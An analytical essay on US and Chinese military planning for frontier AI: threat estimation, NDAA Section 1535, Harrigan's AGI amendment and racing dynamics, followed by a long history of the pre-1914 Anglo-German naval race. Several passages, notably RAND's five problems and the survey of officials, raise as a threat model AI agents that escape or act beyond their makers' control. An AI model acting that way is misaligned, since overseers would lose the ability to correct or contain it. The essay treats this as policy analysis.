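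A Chinese analyst who read American sources the way Americans read Chinese ones would find much to worry about. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers Google's Gemini models to millions of its personnel, and announced that xAI's Grok would follow. DefenseScoop reported this in an article that also described China's military-civil fusion, and the analyst would see GenAI.mil as an American version of that policy. He might conclude that the whole American military now fights with frontier AI, although the launch drew mixed reviews and many questions from users.

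Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is harder for a Chinese analyst to assess. American testers can download Zhipu's models and examine them, but Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of what it could do. The analyst would have to judge it from what Anthropic and its partners published, and he could reasonably suspect that the American military had access to something at least as strong. As in the insurance example, a planner with poor information needs a larger margin, so the secrecy of the best American models gives Chinese planners a reason to prepare for more than they expect. American planners can work with a smaller margin because China releases its models openly.

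Chinese analysts can learn something about American AI by using the models that are on sale, and the Reuters review indicates that military researchers found ways to do so. They can't test how far those models differ from the ones that American companies hold back.

### Xi's instruction to prepare for the worst

On May 30, 2023, Xi told the party's National Security Commission to prepare for "worst-case and extreme scenarios". The instruction extended his older idea of "bottom-line thinking", in which officials identify the worst possible outcome, prepare for it and then work for something better. The same meeting also called for better governance of AI security.

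Taken literally, Xi's speech resembles McNamara's advice to assume a worst plausible case. Xi asks officials to prepare for the worst without asking them to believe it will happen. His instruction also covers far more than war, since the commission deals with threats to party rule, the economy, and supplies of food and energy. An American analyst who cited the speech as evidence that Xi expects war with the United States would be reading too much into it.

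The instruction may affect estimates as well as preparations. After such a speech, a Chinese intelligence officer takes a greater risk by underrating American AI than by overrating it, because underrating it goes against the leader's explicit guidance. American analysts felt a similar pressure to overestimate during the Cold War, without an order from the top. Chinese officers have more to lose, since their system has removed dozens of generals. We can't observe how strong this effect is, because China doesn't release its old estimates.

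Chinese leaders may therefore receive exaggerated reports of both American strength and the PLA's own readiness. The first error makes war look more dangerous and the second makes it look more winnable, so they partly offset each other when leaders decide whether to attack. But both errors favor spending more on military AI, since an official can cite both the rival's strength and his own program's success when asking for money.

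### Whether each side thinks the other is ahead

People who worry about an AI arms race sometimes argue that the United States and China each believe the other is winning. Some Americans have said that China is winning. Nicolas Chaillan, the US Air Force's first chief software officer, told the Financial Times in 2021, soon after he resigned, that China's victory was already "a done deal".

Official American assessments contradict him. The Pentagon's 2025 report says Chinese models are narrowing the gap with American models, which lead the field. The intelligence agencies refer to the United States' leading position in AI innovation. Even the House committees, which wanted to alarm their readers, claimed only that it was no longer safe to assume China was six months behind in cybersecurity.

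Chinese sources mostly agree that the United States leads. The white paper described the PLA as far behind, many of the writers Bresnick studied thought the same about military AI, and the Department of War says the PLA views itself as militarily weaker than the United States. The behavior Reuters documented is consistent with this view, since researchers seldom train their systems on the outputs of models they consider inferior. Chinese writers have reasons to understate China's position. Officers can use a gap to argue for a bigger budget, and a government accused of seeking dominance benefits from looking modest. But the Chinese texts include journals that specialists write for one another, where modesty toward foreigners would serve little purpose.

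In public, the American and Chinese defense establishments both generally regard the United States as ahead in AI, but both fear the direction of change. Americans see their lead shrinking, while Chinese planners see a stronger rival trying to hold China back. Both therefore have a reason to hurry even though they agree on who is ahead now, which limits how much an exchange of accurate information could calm them.

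The two sides may also be comparing different things. American officials worry about how quickly China adopts AI, while Chinese experts worry about American data, combat experience and leading models. Both could be right, since China could be ahead in adoption and the United States in models. If each side planned against the area where its rival looked strongest, both would feel behind in what mattered most.

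## How the Pentagon plans for a rival's frontier AI

American and Chinese planners both fear the direction of change, so they have to prepare for AI that nobody has built yet. In December 2025, Congress used Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law, to tell the Pentagon how to begin. The section concerns future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match or exceed people at any intellectual task.

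### The steering committee

Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act ordered the defense secretary to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs are to lead it, and the other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the Pentagon's chief AI officer. The committee must meet at least every three months (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws).

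Congress gave the committee several jobs, such as forecasting the technology and working out how commanders could override an AI system. It also has to assess adversaries' "possible technological, operational, and doctrinal trajectories" in AI, including any pursuit of AGI, and then develop ways to defend against their use of AI. Assessing "possible" trajectories fits the capabilities doctrine, but the section doesn't require the committee to judge which trajectory is most likely, the question that Kehm complained officers too often forgot.

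It doesn't define AGI either. In July 2025, *S. 2604* (Rounds, 2025) proposed calling the panel the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. Congress chose a broader name and left the members to decide what counts as AGI.

We don't know whether the Pentagon formed the committee on time. It doesn't appear to have announced the committee's formation, and no findings seem to have come out by early December 2026. On March 3, four weeks before the deadline, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana asked Hegseth for a briefing on the department's plans for the committee, which suggests that the committee had not yet started work. If it began on April 1 and met as seldom as the law allows, it would meet about three times before its report is due on January 31, 2027. The deputy secretary has to publish the unclassified part, so outsiders should learn more then, although the estimates of China may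 be in a classified annex.

The report will come late for anyone who wants to use it to secure funding. Presidents normally send Congress a budget request in early February, and the Pentagon has settled most of its part by the end of January. The first budget the report could influence from the start is therefore fiscal 2029, which begins in October 2028, almost three years after Congress passed Section 1535 and nine months after the section expires. The department can move some money faster, especially for software, but a new program usually has to wait for the regular budget cycle.

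### What one senator wanted to know

*Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) includes a letter with the most detailed public list of what the committee might study. In it, Banks asked how well the department could predict a Chinese model's abilities before its release, and what it would need to measure the gap with American models more precisely. He also asked whether the department could detect a secret data center from signs such as power, cooling and chip shipments.

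Senator Banks wrote in a letter that DeepSeek had surprised much of the national security community in 2025. The letter is some evidence that the shock went beyond investors, though it isn't an intelligence record.

Some of Banks's questions concern intentions. He wanted to know which Chinese scientists and officials shape the debate about AGI, how they see its risks, and whether China's leaders are aiming for AI that speeds up AI research. Banks put these questions beside the technical ones, though a planner who strictly followed the capabilities doctrine might skip them. Kehm had similarly wanted a separate paragraph on intentions in every estimate.

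### The proposed AGI Preparedness Initiative

In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina proposed adding an AGI Preparedness Initiative to the duties of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) defines AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts across a wide variety of domains, including cyberattack, persuasion, weapons of mass destruction and self-improvement.

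The amendment is only a proposal, but it lays out how a possible rival capability would lead to a plan, a program or a restriction. The example in the right-hand column is invented.

| Step | What the amendment would require | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Tiers of AGI, with emphasis on what each could do | A tier for models that can break into well-defended networks unaided |
| Watch | Intelligence collection guided by the tiers, and a cell of analysts who report at least once a year | Analysts look for signs that a Chinese model is near that tier |
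| Rehearse | Wargames and other exercises | Players try to move troops to the Pacific while the model attacks shipping software |
| Plan | A way to work the findings into contingency plans within a year | The Pacific plan gains a method of loading ships without the software |
| Counter | A classified research program on countermeasures | Engineers build tools that find and repair the same flaws first |
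| Restrict | Advice on export controls, and strategies to protect model weights | Officials recommend limits on renting chips to the model's developer |

A scenario can pass through all six steps without anyone recording how probable it is. Analysts would have to keep a database of Chinese military AI programs with "assessed capability timelines", which come close to forecasts, but the amendment doesn't require planners to use those timelines in the wargames. Once the attack on shipping software reaches the Pacific plan, an officer may mistake the exercise for a prediction. Writing the estimated probability beside each scenario would take almost no effort.

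The analysts would also work for the office that develops the countermeasures, which gives them the same conflict of interest that the US Air Force had during the missile gap. Under Harrigan's text, the cell must coordinate with the CIA and other intelligence agencies, which should help, but it doesn't have to print their dissents. Dissenting footnotes from the State Department and the Army were among the most useful parts of the Cold War estimates.

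The amendment covers more than China. It would have the office study whether the Pentagon should run its own secure project to build AGI, and how to avoid dangers that come from the competition itself.

### What happened to the proposal

Moolenaar's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* had proposed a similar initiative in 2025. With Honor Action (2026), a group that works with veterans in Congress, asked senators in March 2026 to add AGI threats to the AI chief's duties and to have the Pentagon's annual China report cover progress toward AGI.

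The House adopted Harrigan's amendment. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists it as number 153, in a batch of 54 that members passed together by voice vote. The batch also included a report on LED lighting for ships and a provision in favor of naming a warship the USS Phoenix. The one-line summary given to members mentioned tracking Chinese AI but not AGI. The vote therefore shows that nobody objected strongly, but it is weak evidence of how seriously the House takes AGI. The House probably adopted the June text, because the House Rules Committee marks many other amendments as revised but not this one.

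The House then passed the whole bill by 216 votes to 212, as Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. The Senate's bill had stalled a week earlier, on July 14, when a motion to begin debating it won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The two chambers still had separate versions in mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared them in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. Congress doesn't appear to have passed a final act by early December, so the initiative is not law, and negotiators could still drop it.

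In November the Pentagon renamed the office that would run it. The office's mission and programs stayed the same, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). The government now uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. Some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate, as Terrill noted in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026). A Chinese analyst who missed the change in vocabulary could easily conclude that the American military had set up an office to build superintelligence.

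### Why frontier AI is hard to count like a weapon

Unlike the Soviet missiles that analysts counted, frontier AI is not ordered by a government, does not take years to build and does more than one thing.

Private companies build most frontier AI. A model that a Chinese developer trains to sell programming help may also give the army a hacking tool that nobody in Beijing ordered, so there may be no military decision for a spy to discover. American planners also depend on companies to learn what their own side has. The strongest American models may be unreleased, and a planner who doesn't know about them can't make a net assessment. Harrigan proposes sending Pentagon staff to work at AI companies for at least 90 days at a time and having the office review developers' safety frameworks.

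Models also change faster than reports. Suppose that the best Chinese model always trails the best American one by five months, and that analysts write one assessment each January. From June through December, the Chinese model would be better than any model that existed when the analysts wrote their assessment. An assessment that was accurate in January could be dangerously low by autumn. Analysts would do better to report the rate of change and update it whenever a major model appears. Adding a fixed margin wouldn't work, because the right margin grows every month.

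The third difficulty is that one model has many uses, and a single tier can hide which of them are dangerous. Suppose models are scored from 1 to 3, and model A scores 3 in cyberattack but 1 in both weapons research and deception, while model B scores 2 in all three. A ranks as more dangerous if the tier depends on a model's best score, but B does if it depends on the average. A network defender needs to know about A and a biodefense planner about B, so the tiers will be most useful if the Pentagon keeps a separate one for each kind of danger. Harrigan's list of priorities, which includes autonomy and the ability to build stronger AI, would allow that.

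Counting AI models would help little with any of this. The Joint Chiefs' definition of a capability still works, but analysts have to apply it many times to the same model.

### Staying ahead as a goal

The executive branch can act without waiting for the NDAA. President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in the national security agencies in June 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that in the fall Trump named Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, as one of four leaders of the White House force, which has no authority in law.

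Officials usually describe the aim as keeping a lead, and in August Michael discussed the possibility of losing it. Hegseth told a Senate committee, "We absolutely have to stay ahead," according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. The article also describes a policy of turning intelligence about foreign equipment into weapons much faster.

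Staying ahead is an awkward goal for a planner because it has no upper limit. McNamara could work out how many warheads deterrence required and call the rest a surplus, but nobody has made a similar calculation for AI. As long as the aim is to be ahead, every increase in the estimate of China's AI capability requires more American effort.

So far most of the new money has gone to areas other than frontier AI. The Senate Appropriations Committee proposed about $92 billion more in discretionary defense funds for 2027 than the president had requested, citing a threat from "increasingly aligned adversaries". Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists munitions, drones, missile defense and shipbuilding among the areas that would receive the money. Frontier AI is not on that list, though drones and missile defense may use a good deal of AI. Neither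 Section 1535 nor Harrigan's amendment sets aside any money.

### RAND's five problems

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND made the best-known case for planning before the facts are clear, in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). They considered AGI plausible but thought nobody could say when it would arrive or what would follow. They argued that physicists who learned of nuclear fission in 1938 could see a technical path to a bomb, whereas AGI offers no such clear path from a scientific advance to a particular weapon.

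They therefore listed five problems that AGI might cause:

- a sudden "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so complete that the victim can't retaliate;
- slower shifts in national power, for instance because one economy uses AI better;
- help for people without expertise who want to build weapons of mass destruction;
- artificial agents that act on their own in ways their makers can't control;
- instability, as states that expect AGI to give the winner an advantage become readier to use force.

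Mitre and Predd suggested judging any strategy against all five, since progress on one can make another worse. For example, a crash program to get the wonder weapon first might frighten a rival into attacking. Secrecy could protect the program but leave fewer people able to notice a system behaving strangely.

This is a better argument for early planning than any single forecast. But the five problems come without probabilities, so a planner can't use them to decide how much to spend on each. Because the worst outcome of each is catastrophic, together they could justify almost any budget. They are more useful for finding precautions that help in several cases. Better-defended networks, for example, would blunt a rival's cyberattack, make model weights harder to steal and limit what a runaway system could reach.

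Only part of the list is about rivals. An American system could escape control or help a terrorist as easily as a Chinese one, and planners who consider only what China might do would miss the risks from American systems.

### The argument over racing

Critics think the race is partly imaginary. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that Americans had overstated the evidence of a Chinese national drive for AGI. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, wrote in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military spending on AI did not amount to an arms race. He still worried that believing in one would lead armies to cut corners on testing.

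Scharre's worry exposes a gap in the insurance argument for high estimates. Suppose the Pentagon can put a new model into service today or test it for three months first. Without the tests, there is a 4 percent chance of a disastrous failure. Being overtaken by China during those months would be equally bad, and the best estimate of that chance is 2 percent. The Pentagon should therefore test, but a cautious planner who raises the 2 percent to 10 to be safe will conclude that it should skip the tests. The overestimate leads the Pentagon to give up protection, whereas in the earlier examples it led a country to acquire too much. If China reasons the same way, the chance that at least one of the two systems fails is about 8 percent.

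Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out a fuller version in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team decides how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's choice determines the risk of disaster. More teams and more hostility between them can raise the risk. The researchers were surprised to find that better information about everyone's abilities can raise it too, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that a small cut in safety would put it in front.

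That result is uncomfortable but compatible with the Cold War record, in which better observation reduced the errors in estimates. Information corrects a mistaken estimate, but if coming first is worth nearly everything, knowing that the race is close is a reason to hurry. The model assumes that coming first is worth that much, and the result matters much less if second place is tolerable.

Supporters of urgent planning have good replies. A Chinese company seeking only profit may still build a model that the PLA can use, so the capability deserves attention whether or not Beijing is racing. This argument applies the capabilities doctrine and is a fairly good answer to Ó hÉigeartaigh's point about intentions. The missile gap is an imperfect precedent because analysts can test China's best open models directly. And if the United States slowed down alone, Chinese developers might overtake it.

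These replies justify watching China closely and repairing networks quickly, but not skipping tests. They are an even weaker argument for a secret government project to build AGI first. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who take the rivalry with China very seriously, warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that such a project would invite sabotage, because a rival would act to stop another state from gaining a monopoly. Banks asked how China might sabotage American AI development, and Harrigan's analysts would look for exploitable weaknesses in Chinese systems. Planners in each country can use the other's preparations to justify their own.

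Some people inside government share the concern about haste. In a survey covered by DiMolfetta (2026) in Nextgov, dozens of current and former officials put the risk of people losing control of AI at one in ten or higher. Nearly half of those surveyed serve or have served in the Defense Department. In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, Foushee proposed that the Pentagon review catastrophic risks from its own use of advanced AI. By contrast, Hegseth told the department in his January 2026 AI strategy to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what its operators intend.

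Much of the disagreement is about whether a lead would last. If AI abilities double every six months, a four-month lead makes the leader about 1.6 times as capable. If AI takes over AI research and the doubling time falls to one month, the same lead makes it 16 times as capable. Chinese developers have repeatedly caught up with American models within months, which suggests that leads have been worth less than racers assume. But planners can't infer from that record what would happen if the doubling time fell sharply. Banks's question about AI that speeds up AI research is therefore the most important one on his list, and the hardest to answer by watching China.

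## Trade and naval planning between Britain and Germany before 1914

The United States and China trade heavily with each other while their armed forces plan for war. Britain and Germany did the same before 1914. In 1913 Britain bought about £80 million worth of goods from Germany, a tenth of its imports, and sold Germany about £41 million worth of British goods, or 8 percent of its exports. Britain was Germany's largest customer and took 14 percent of German exports. Trade in each direction had grown by roughly a third since 1905, even though the two countries were racing to build battleships.

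Britain and Germany also had close financial ties. London banks guaranteed many of the bills that paid for German trade, and Lloyd's, the London insurance market, insured much of the German merchant fleet. In 1911 and 1912 a British government committee studied how a war would affect trade. It learned that underwriters at Lloyd's would feel bound to pay German owners for ships that the Royal Navy sank.

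### Counting battleships

The two-power standard, which Britain adopted in 1889, required the Royal Navy to have more battleships than the next two strongest navies combined. The standard suited planners who judged by capabilities, because it depended on the size of foreign fleets, not on how friendly their governments were. In *Memorandum on the General Naval Situation* (1912), a secret paper for Canada's prime minister, the Admiralty insisted that comparing fleets implied nothing unfriendly.

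Germany built to a published plan. Sondhaus, in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, traces the navy laws that Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the naval secretary, steered through the German parliament, the Reichstag:

| Law | What it provided |
|---|---|
| 1898 | 19 battleships |
| 1900 | 38 battleships by 1920 |
| 1906 | 20 large cruisers in place of 14 |
| 1908 | Replacement after 20 years in place of 25, with four large ships a year until 1911 and then two |

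Tirpitz called the fleet a peaceful lever that would make Britain recognize Germany as a world power. Naval strategists of the time thought that a fleet two-thirds the size of its opponent had an even chance of winning a battle. Tirpitz therefore did not need to match the Royal Navy, but he did need Britain to let its numerical advantage shrink. He refused serious negotiations until the program was complete.

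In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a faster and more heavily armed battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Britain's long lead in older battleships became much less valuable. Germany had built or begun about 30 battleships by the end of 1907, but only five were of the new type. Because there were so few dreadnoughts, each one mattered more. Four unexpected battleships would add 13 percent to a fleet of 30, but 31 percent to a forecast of 13 dreadnoughts.

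### Crowe's argument that Britain need not choose

Eyre Crowe's *Memorandum on the present state of British Relations with France and Germany* (1907) made the classic argument for guarding against German power whatever Germany intended. Crowe, a Foreign Office official, offered two explanations of German policy. Germany might be deliberately seeking dominance in Europe and at sea, which would eventually threaten Britain's existence. Or it might only be promoting its trade and influence wherever it peacefully could, with no clear plan.

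Crowe saw a flaw in the first explanation, because a Germany plotting to destroy British power would have taken great care to stay on good terms with Britain, and it had instead picked one quarrel after another. He didn't think the German navy could show which explanation was right, since Germany would be wise to build as strong a fleet as it could afford under either one.

Crowe concluded that the government did not have to decide whether German expansion was deliberate. Unplanned expansion could become deliberate at any stage, and a dominant position that Germany reached without planning to would be as great a menace as one it had seized on purpose.

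His advice was milder than this may suggest. He thought Britain should not object to German shipbuilding, because trying to dictate would only encourage it. Britain should instead lay down two ships for every German one until the Germans saw that the contest was hopeless, and stop making concessions for which it got nothing in return.

The argument works better for ships than for diplomacy. If the German fleet would be equally dangerous whether or not Germany had a hostile plan, Britain needed much the same defenses either way. But how much Britain should spend still depended on how likely Germany was to use its fleet, and a government without a hostile plan might respond well to concessions that would only strengthen a hostile government. On the question of concessions, Crowe reviewed 20 years of German conduct, which he compared to a blackmailer's. He therefore relied heavily on evidence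 about German intentions, and a former colleague challenged him on that evidence.

### Sanderson's reply

Thomas Sanderson had recently retired as the Foreign Office's senior official and had carried out much of the policy that Crowe criticized. In February 1907 he wrote a reply, which the official edition of the documents prints with Crowe's marginal comments. Sanderson went through the disputes one by one and denied that they added up to an "unchequered record of black deeds". He saw Germany as a helpful but demanding friend that bargained hard. It had been united for only 35 years, had strong neighbors on both sides, and was touchy about being ignored.

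Sanderson also wrote that, to a foreigner reading British newspapers, the empire must seem like a giant sprawled over the globe, with gouty fingers and toes that nobody could approach without setting off a scream. He thought Germany's territorial sins since 1871 were light compared with Britain's. This was an early description of the security dilemma by someone who had helped to run the empire. Sanderson thought it made no sense for Germany to want a quarrel with Britain, although Germany might want to be better placed to face one.

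That last point largely supported Crowe's case, since he wanted to guard against a Germany better placed to face a quarrel. Sanderson also expected German public opinion to restrain the government over time. Crowe answered that no such tendency was visible and that it would be imprudent to plan on it. But the two men disagreed mostly about the past, and Crowe largely accepted Sanderson's conclusion that Britain should leave room for German enterprise where no important British interest was at stake.

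Crowe's memorandum was read much more widely than Sanderson's reply. Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, sent the memorandum to the prime minister and several other ministers. When he received Sanderson's reply, he wrote, "It may all come to rest now." Unlike the dissents in later American estimates, Sanderson's objections were not attached to the memorandum, so ministers who read Crowe could easily have missed them.

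### The evidence behind the 1909 scare

In late 1908 the Admiralty began to suspect that Germany was building warships faster than German law allowed. It had assumed that Germany would have no more than 13 dreadnoughts (including battlecruisers, which were faster and more lightly armored) by the spring of 1912. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* shows that the alarm that followed was based on numerous reports that were partly correct. Historians had long attributed it to gossip or to the navy's desire for more money.

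Captain Herbert Heath, the naval attaché in Berlin, reported in October 1908 that Germany had already placed contracts for two battleships that were not due until the following April. Trevor Dawson, a director of the arms company Vickers, then went to see the Schichau shipyard in Danzig for himself. The shipyard turned him away, so he walked out on the rough ice in front of it and saw workers starting the keel of a large battleship. Nickel was used in guns and armor, and Dawson also reported that Krupp, the main German maker of naval guns, was buying about as much of it for half a year as all the main British arms firms used in a year.

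At the end of March 1909, Tirpitz admitted that his office had promised two ship contracts early. He said he did it to get a better price and that the ships would still take 36 months from the official date of April 1. The Admiralty did not believe him. Admiral John Fisher, the head of the navy, wanted "a large margin against lying", and a Foreign Office clerk, Gerald Spicer, wrote that what mattered was "what they can do when the need arises".

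The estimates in circulation differed greatly:

| Source | German dreadnoughts in 1912 |
|---|---|
| Tirpitz, March 1909 | 13, but only late in the year |
| Admiralty and Prime Minister Herbert Asquith | 17 by spring |
| Admiralty's higher possibility | 21 by spring |
| Arthur Balfour, leader of the opposition | 21 to 25 by July |
| Real number | 10 in spring |

Balfour's figures come from The Spectator (1909). The Admiralty's estimate of 17 German dreadnoughts was 70 percent too high. Tirpitz had been far more accurate, but the British had good reason to distrust him because he had just concealed two contracts. Khrushchev would likewise be more accurate about Soviet military manpower in 1960.

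### How the Admiralty reached seventeen

The first 13 ships included all those in Germany's 1909 program. To have 17 by April 1912, Germany would also have needed to finish the four ships of its 1910 program. The Admiralty's director of intelligence, Edmond Slade, saw no reason why German yards could not finish a ship in little more than two years, but they took 36 to 40 months. The next table shows when a ship of the 1910 program would have been ready, using 27 months for Slade's estimate and 38 for the actual building time.

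| Order placed | Built in 27 months | Built in 38 months |
|---|---|---|
| On schedule, April 1910 | July 1912 | June 1913 |
| Five months early, November 1909 | February 1912 | January 1913 |

Germany reaches 17 ships by April 1912 in only one of the four combinations, in which it orders early for a second year and also builds about a third faster than it ever had. The Admiralty had excellent evidence of early orders in the first year, but these gained Germany only five months. The assumed building speed gained it eleven months, and the evidence for that was much weaker.

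British observers toured the German shipyards and gun works and were impressed, but they missed two bottlenecks that no tour would have revealed. The German navy kept changing designs and delaying inspections, and one group of firms made nearly all the armor and regularly delivered it late. American analysts later made a similar mistake about Soviet missile production.

The Admiralty had probably also heard the right explanation at the start. Philip Dumas, Heath's predecessor, later wrote that he told Fisher in August 1908 that the Germans were starting ships slightly early to keep shipyard workers employed during a slump. Dumas was writing with hindsight, but Fisher gave the same reason in a letter ten days after their meeting. As more alarming reports came in, this innocent explanation dropped out of the discussion.

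Seligmann considers the worst-case reading prudent and makes a good case that it was sincere, though sincerity didn't make the estimate of building speed any better. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, had built his career on cutting spending and risked it by demanding more ships. The Admiralty also distrusted H. H. Mulliner, an arms manufacturer who brought it alarming news about Krupp, because he stood to profit.

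### Eight ships

McKenna and the admirals first asked for six dreadnoughts and then for eight. David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer, and Winston Churchill wanted no more than four. In February 1909 the cabinet agreed to build four at once and another four if German building made them necessary. The opposition and much of the press campaigned for all eight under the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait."

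Arthur Lee moved the opposition's vote of censure in March. He fully accepted that the German government of the day did not intend to speed up its program further. "But Governments change and circumstances alter," he said (Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, 1909). He therefore wanted naval safety not to depend on diplomacy.

In July McKenna announced that Britain would build the second four ships as well. By then he was also citing new battleships in Italy and Austria-Hungary. In Hansard's *Shipbuilding naval policy*, he argues that British restraint had failed as an example, since Britain had laid down eight large ships in three years while Germany laid down eleven. The complaint was fair, but the episode was a weak test of whether restraint can reassure a rival, because Britain had cut its program while it was comfortably ahead, at little risk to its safety, and German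 law had already fixed most of the German program.

Making the second four ships conditional was a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but the government gave up the chance to wait. By March 1910 Britain had committed itself to all eight, while Germany had still not ordered its next four, as McKenna confirmed in Hansard (1910). Even at Slade's building speed, those German ships could no longer be ready by the spring of 1912.

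Before the scare Britain had 12 dreadnoughts built or under construction. Four more would have given it 16, a lead of 60 percent over the ten that Germany actually completed by the spring of 1912. The Admiralty later adopted that margin as its official standard. On these figures the second four ships, at about £2 million each, were surplus in 1912. They were useful in the war, when losses and distant duties made the British margin thin for a time in late 1914, though nobody had ordered them for that reason.

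Naval spending also had political effects. Lloyd George raised taxes on the rich to pay for both battleships and old-age pensions, and the House of Lords rejected his budget, which set off a constitutional crisis. In Germany, Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow failed to get his tax reform through the Reichstag and resigned. Trade had made both countries rich enough for a naval race, but Germany had more difficulty turning its wealth into tax revenue.

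### The talks on exchanging naval information

On March 10, 1909, Grey suggested that each country let the other's naval attaché inspect its large ships under construction. An attaché who visited every few months could have seen how fast the hulls and armor were going up, which would have answered the main question behind the scare. Sondhaus writes that the Germans refused because Tirpitz wanted to hide the size and quality of his latest designs, not the number of ships. A country that hides the quality of its ships can still lead others to suspect that it is hiding how many it has.

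Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, who succeeded Bülow in July 1909, was more willing to talk. But in November he asked for a political agreement under which each country would stay neutral if a third power attacked the other. Britain had settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and Grey would not put those understandings at risk. The German naval offers also mostly delayed some of the ships and did not reduce the planned fleet.

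A narrower agreement, to exchange information, seemed possible for a while. *Pulling Away from the Precipice* (Seligmann, 2024) describes how a new attaché, Hugh Watson, promoted the idea so eagerly in 1910 that the Foreign Office reprimanded him for meddling in politics. After his efforts failed, Watson grew more suspicious of Tirpitz. In April 1911 Grey told Parliament that an exchange might remove distrust and so reduce spending, even without a limit on ships (Hansard, 1911). The same week McKenna announced that both governments had agreed in principle (Evening Post, *Germany and Britain*, 1911).

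Britain and Germany never settled the details. That summer Germany sent a gunboat to Agadir, in Morocco, causing a crisis in which Britain backed France. In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to try again for a wider settlement. Germany still wanted a promise of neutrality, Britain would promise only not to join an unprovoked attack, and Tirpitz got another navy law. Bolen (1949), in *Kiderlen's Policy in Anglo-German Naval Conversations, 1909-1912*, sees the German side of the talks as an attempt to draw Britain away from France and Russia, which would mean that getting the information was never Berlin's main aim.

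Even a completely honest list of the Royal Navy's ships would have understated what Britain could soon send to sea, because British yards were also building warships for other countries. Germany assumed that Britain would seize these ships in a war, according to a Berlin newspaper report in the Grey River Argus' *Britain and Germany* (1912). In August 1914, Britain did take over two battleships that its yards had built for Turkey.

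### Why the race eased after 1912

German building slowed from four large ships a year to two or three. The 1908 law had scheduled part of this slowdown. Tirpitz had hoped to fill the gap with new laws, but he added only three battleships, in 1912. Money was short, and the German army now had a stronger claim on it because Russia was recovering from its defeat by Japan in 1905. Large army bills followed in 1912 and 1913.

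British policy also contributed. Churchill, who took charge of the navy in late 1911, publicly dropped the two-power standard and promised to keep 60 percent more dreadnoughts than Germany. By early 1913 Tirpitz had indicated that he could accept roughly that ratio. This is decent evidence for Crowe's prediction that Germany would lose heart if Britain plainly meant to outbuild it, though the Russian threat might have produced the same result even if Britain had built no extra ships. Churchill also proposed that both countries stop building for a year. Germany's rulers and many people in Britain opposed the idea, according to the International Churchill Society (2015).

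By August 1914 Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and Germany had 17. The two governments had recently cooperated during wars in the Balkans and negotiated over a railway to Baghdad. They still went to war, after a crisis between Austria-Hungary and Serbia drew in both countries' allies.

### Angell, Copeland and the value of trade

Norman Angell, a British journalist and the best-known advocate of interdependence, argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that conquest was no longer profitable. Modern wealth depended on credit and contracts, which an invader would destroy in trying to seize that wealth. If a German army looted the Bank of England, the panic would ruin German banks and merchants too. Angell called war futile, though many people remember him as having called it impossible. He opposed cutting the British defense budget as long as other Europeans still believed that conquest was profitable,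 and so accepted that planners had to prepare for a rival who didn't understand interdependence.

The war did little to refute his economics, since even the winners ended it poorer. But British naval planners cared less about whether Germany would gain from a war than about what Britain would lose in one. Britain imported about four-fifths of its wheat, so losing control of the sea could mean starvation. In the earlier insurance formula, foreign trade increased the harm Britain would suffer if it underestimated the German fleet. Britain's worldwide trade was therefore a reason to want a larger navy, even though its trade with Germany may have been a reason to want peace. German naval enthusiasts likewise argued that Germany's trade called for a larger German navy.

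Dale Copeland, an American political scientist, argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that dependence on trade encourages peace only when leaders expect the trade to continue. If they expect a rival to cut them off, the same dependence makes them more willing to fight, so he thinks the level of trade is the wrong thing to measure. Suppose that continued trade is worth 10 units to a country and that losing it would do 20 units of harm, because its industries have come to rely on imports. With a 90 percent chance that trade continues, the expected value of depending on it is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20, or 7. With a 60 percent chance it is −2, even though the current level of trade is the same.

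German leaders had reasons to worry about future trade. In 1903 the British politician Joseph Chamberlain began a campaign for tariffs that would favor the empire, and his party fought the elections of 1910 partly on that program. This fits Copeland's theory better than rising trade fits the simple belief that trade brings peace. But expectations are hard to measure, and the naval rivalry partly shaped them, since a German who expected a British blockade would have been pessimistic about trade under any tariff.

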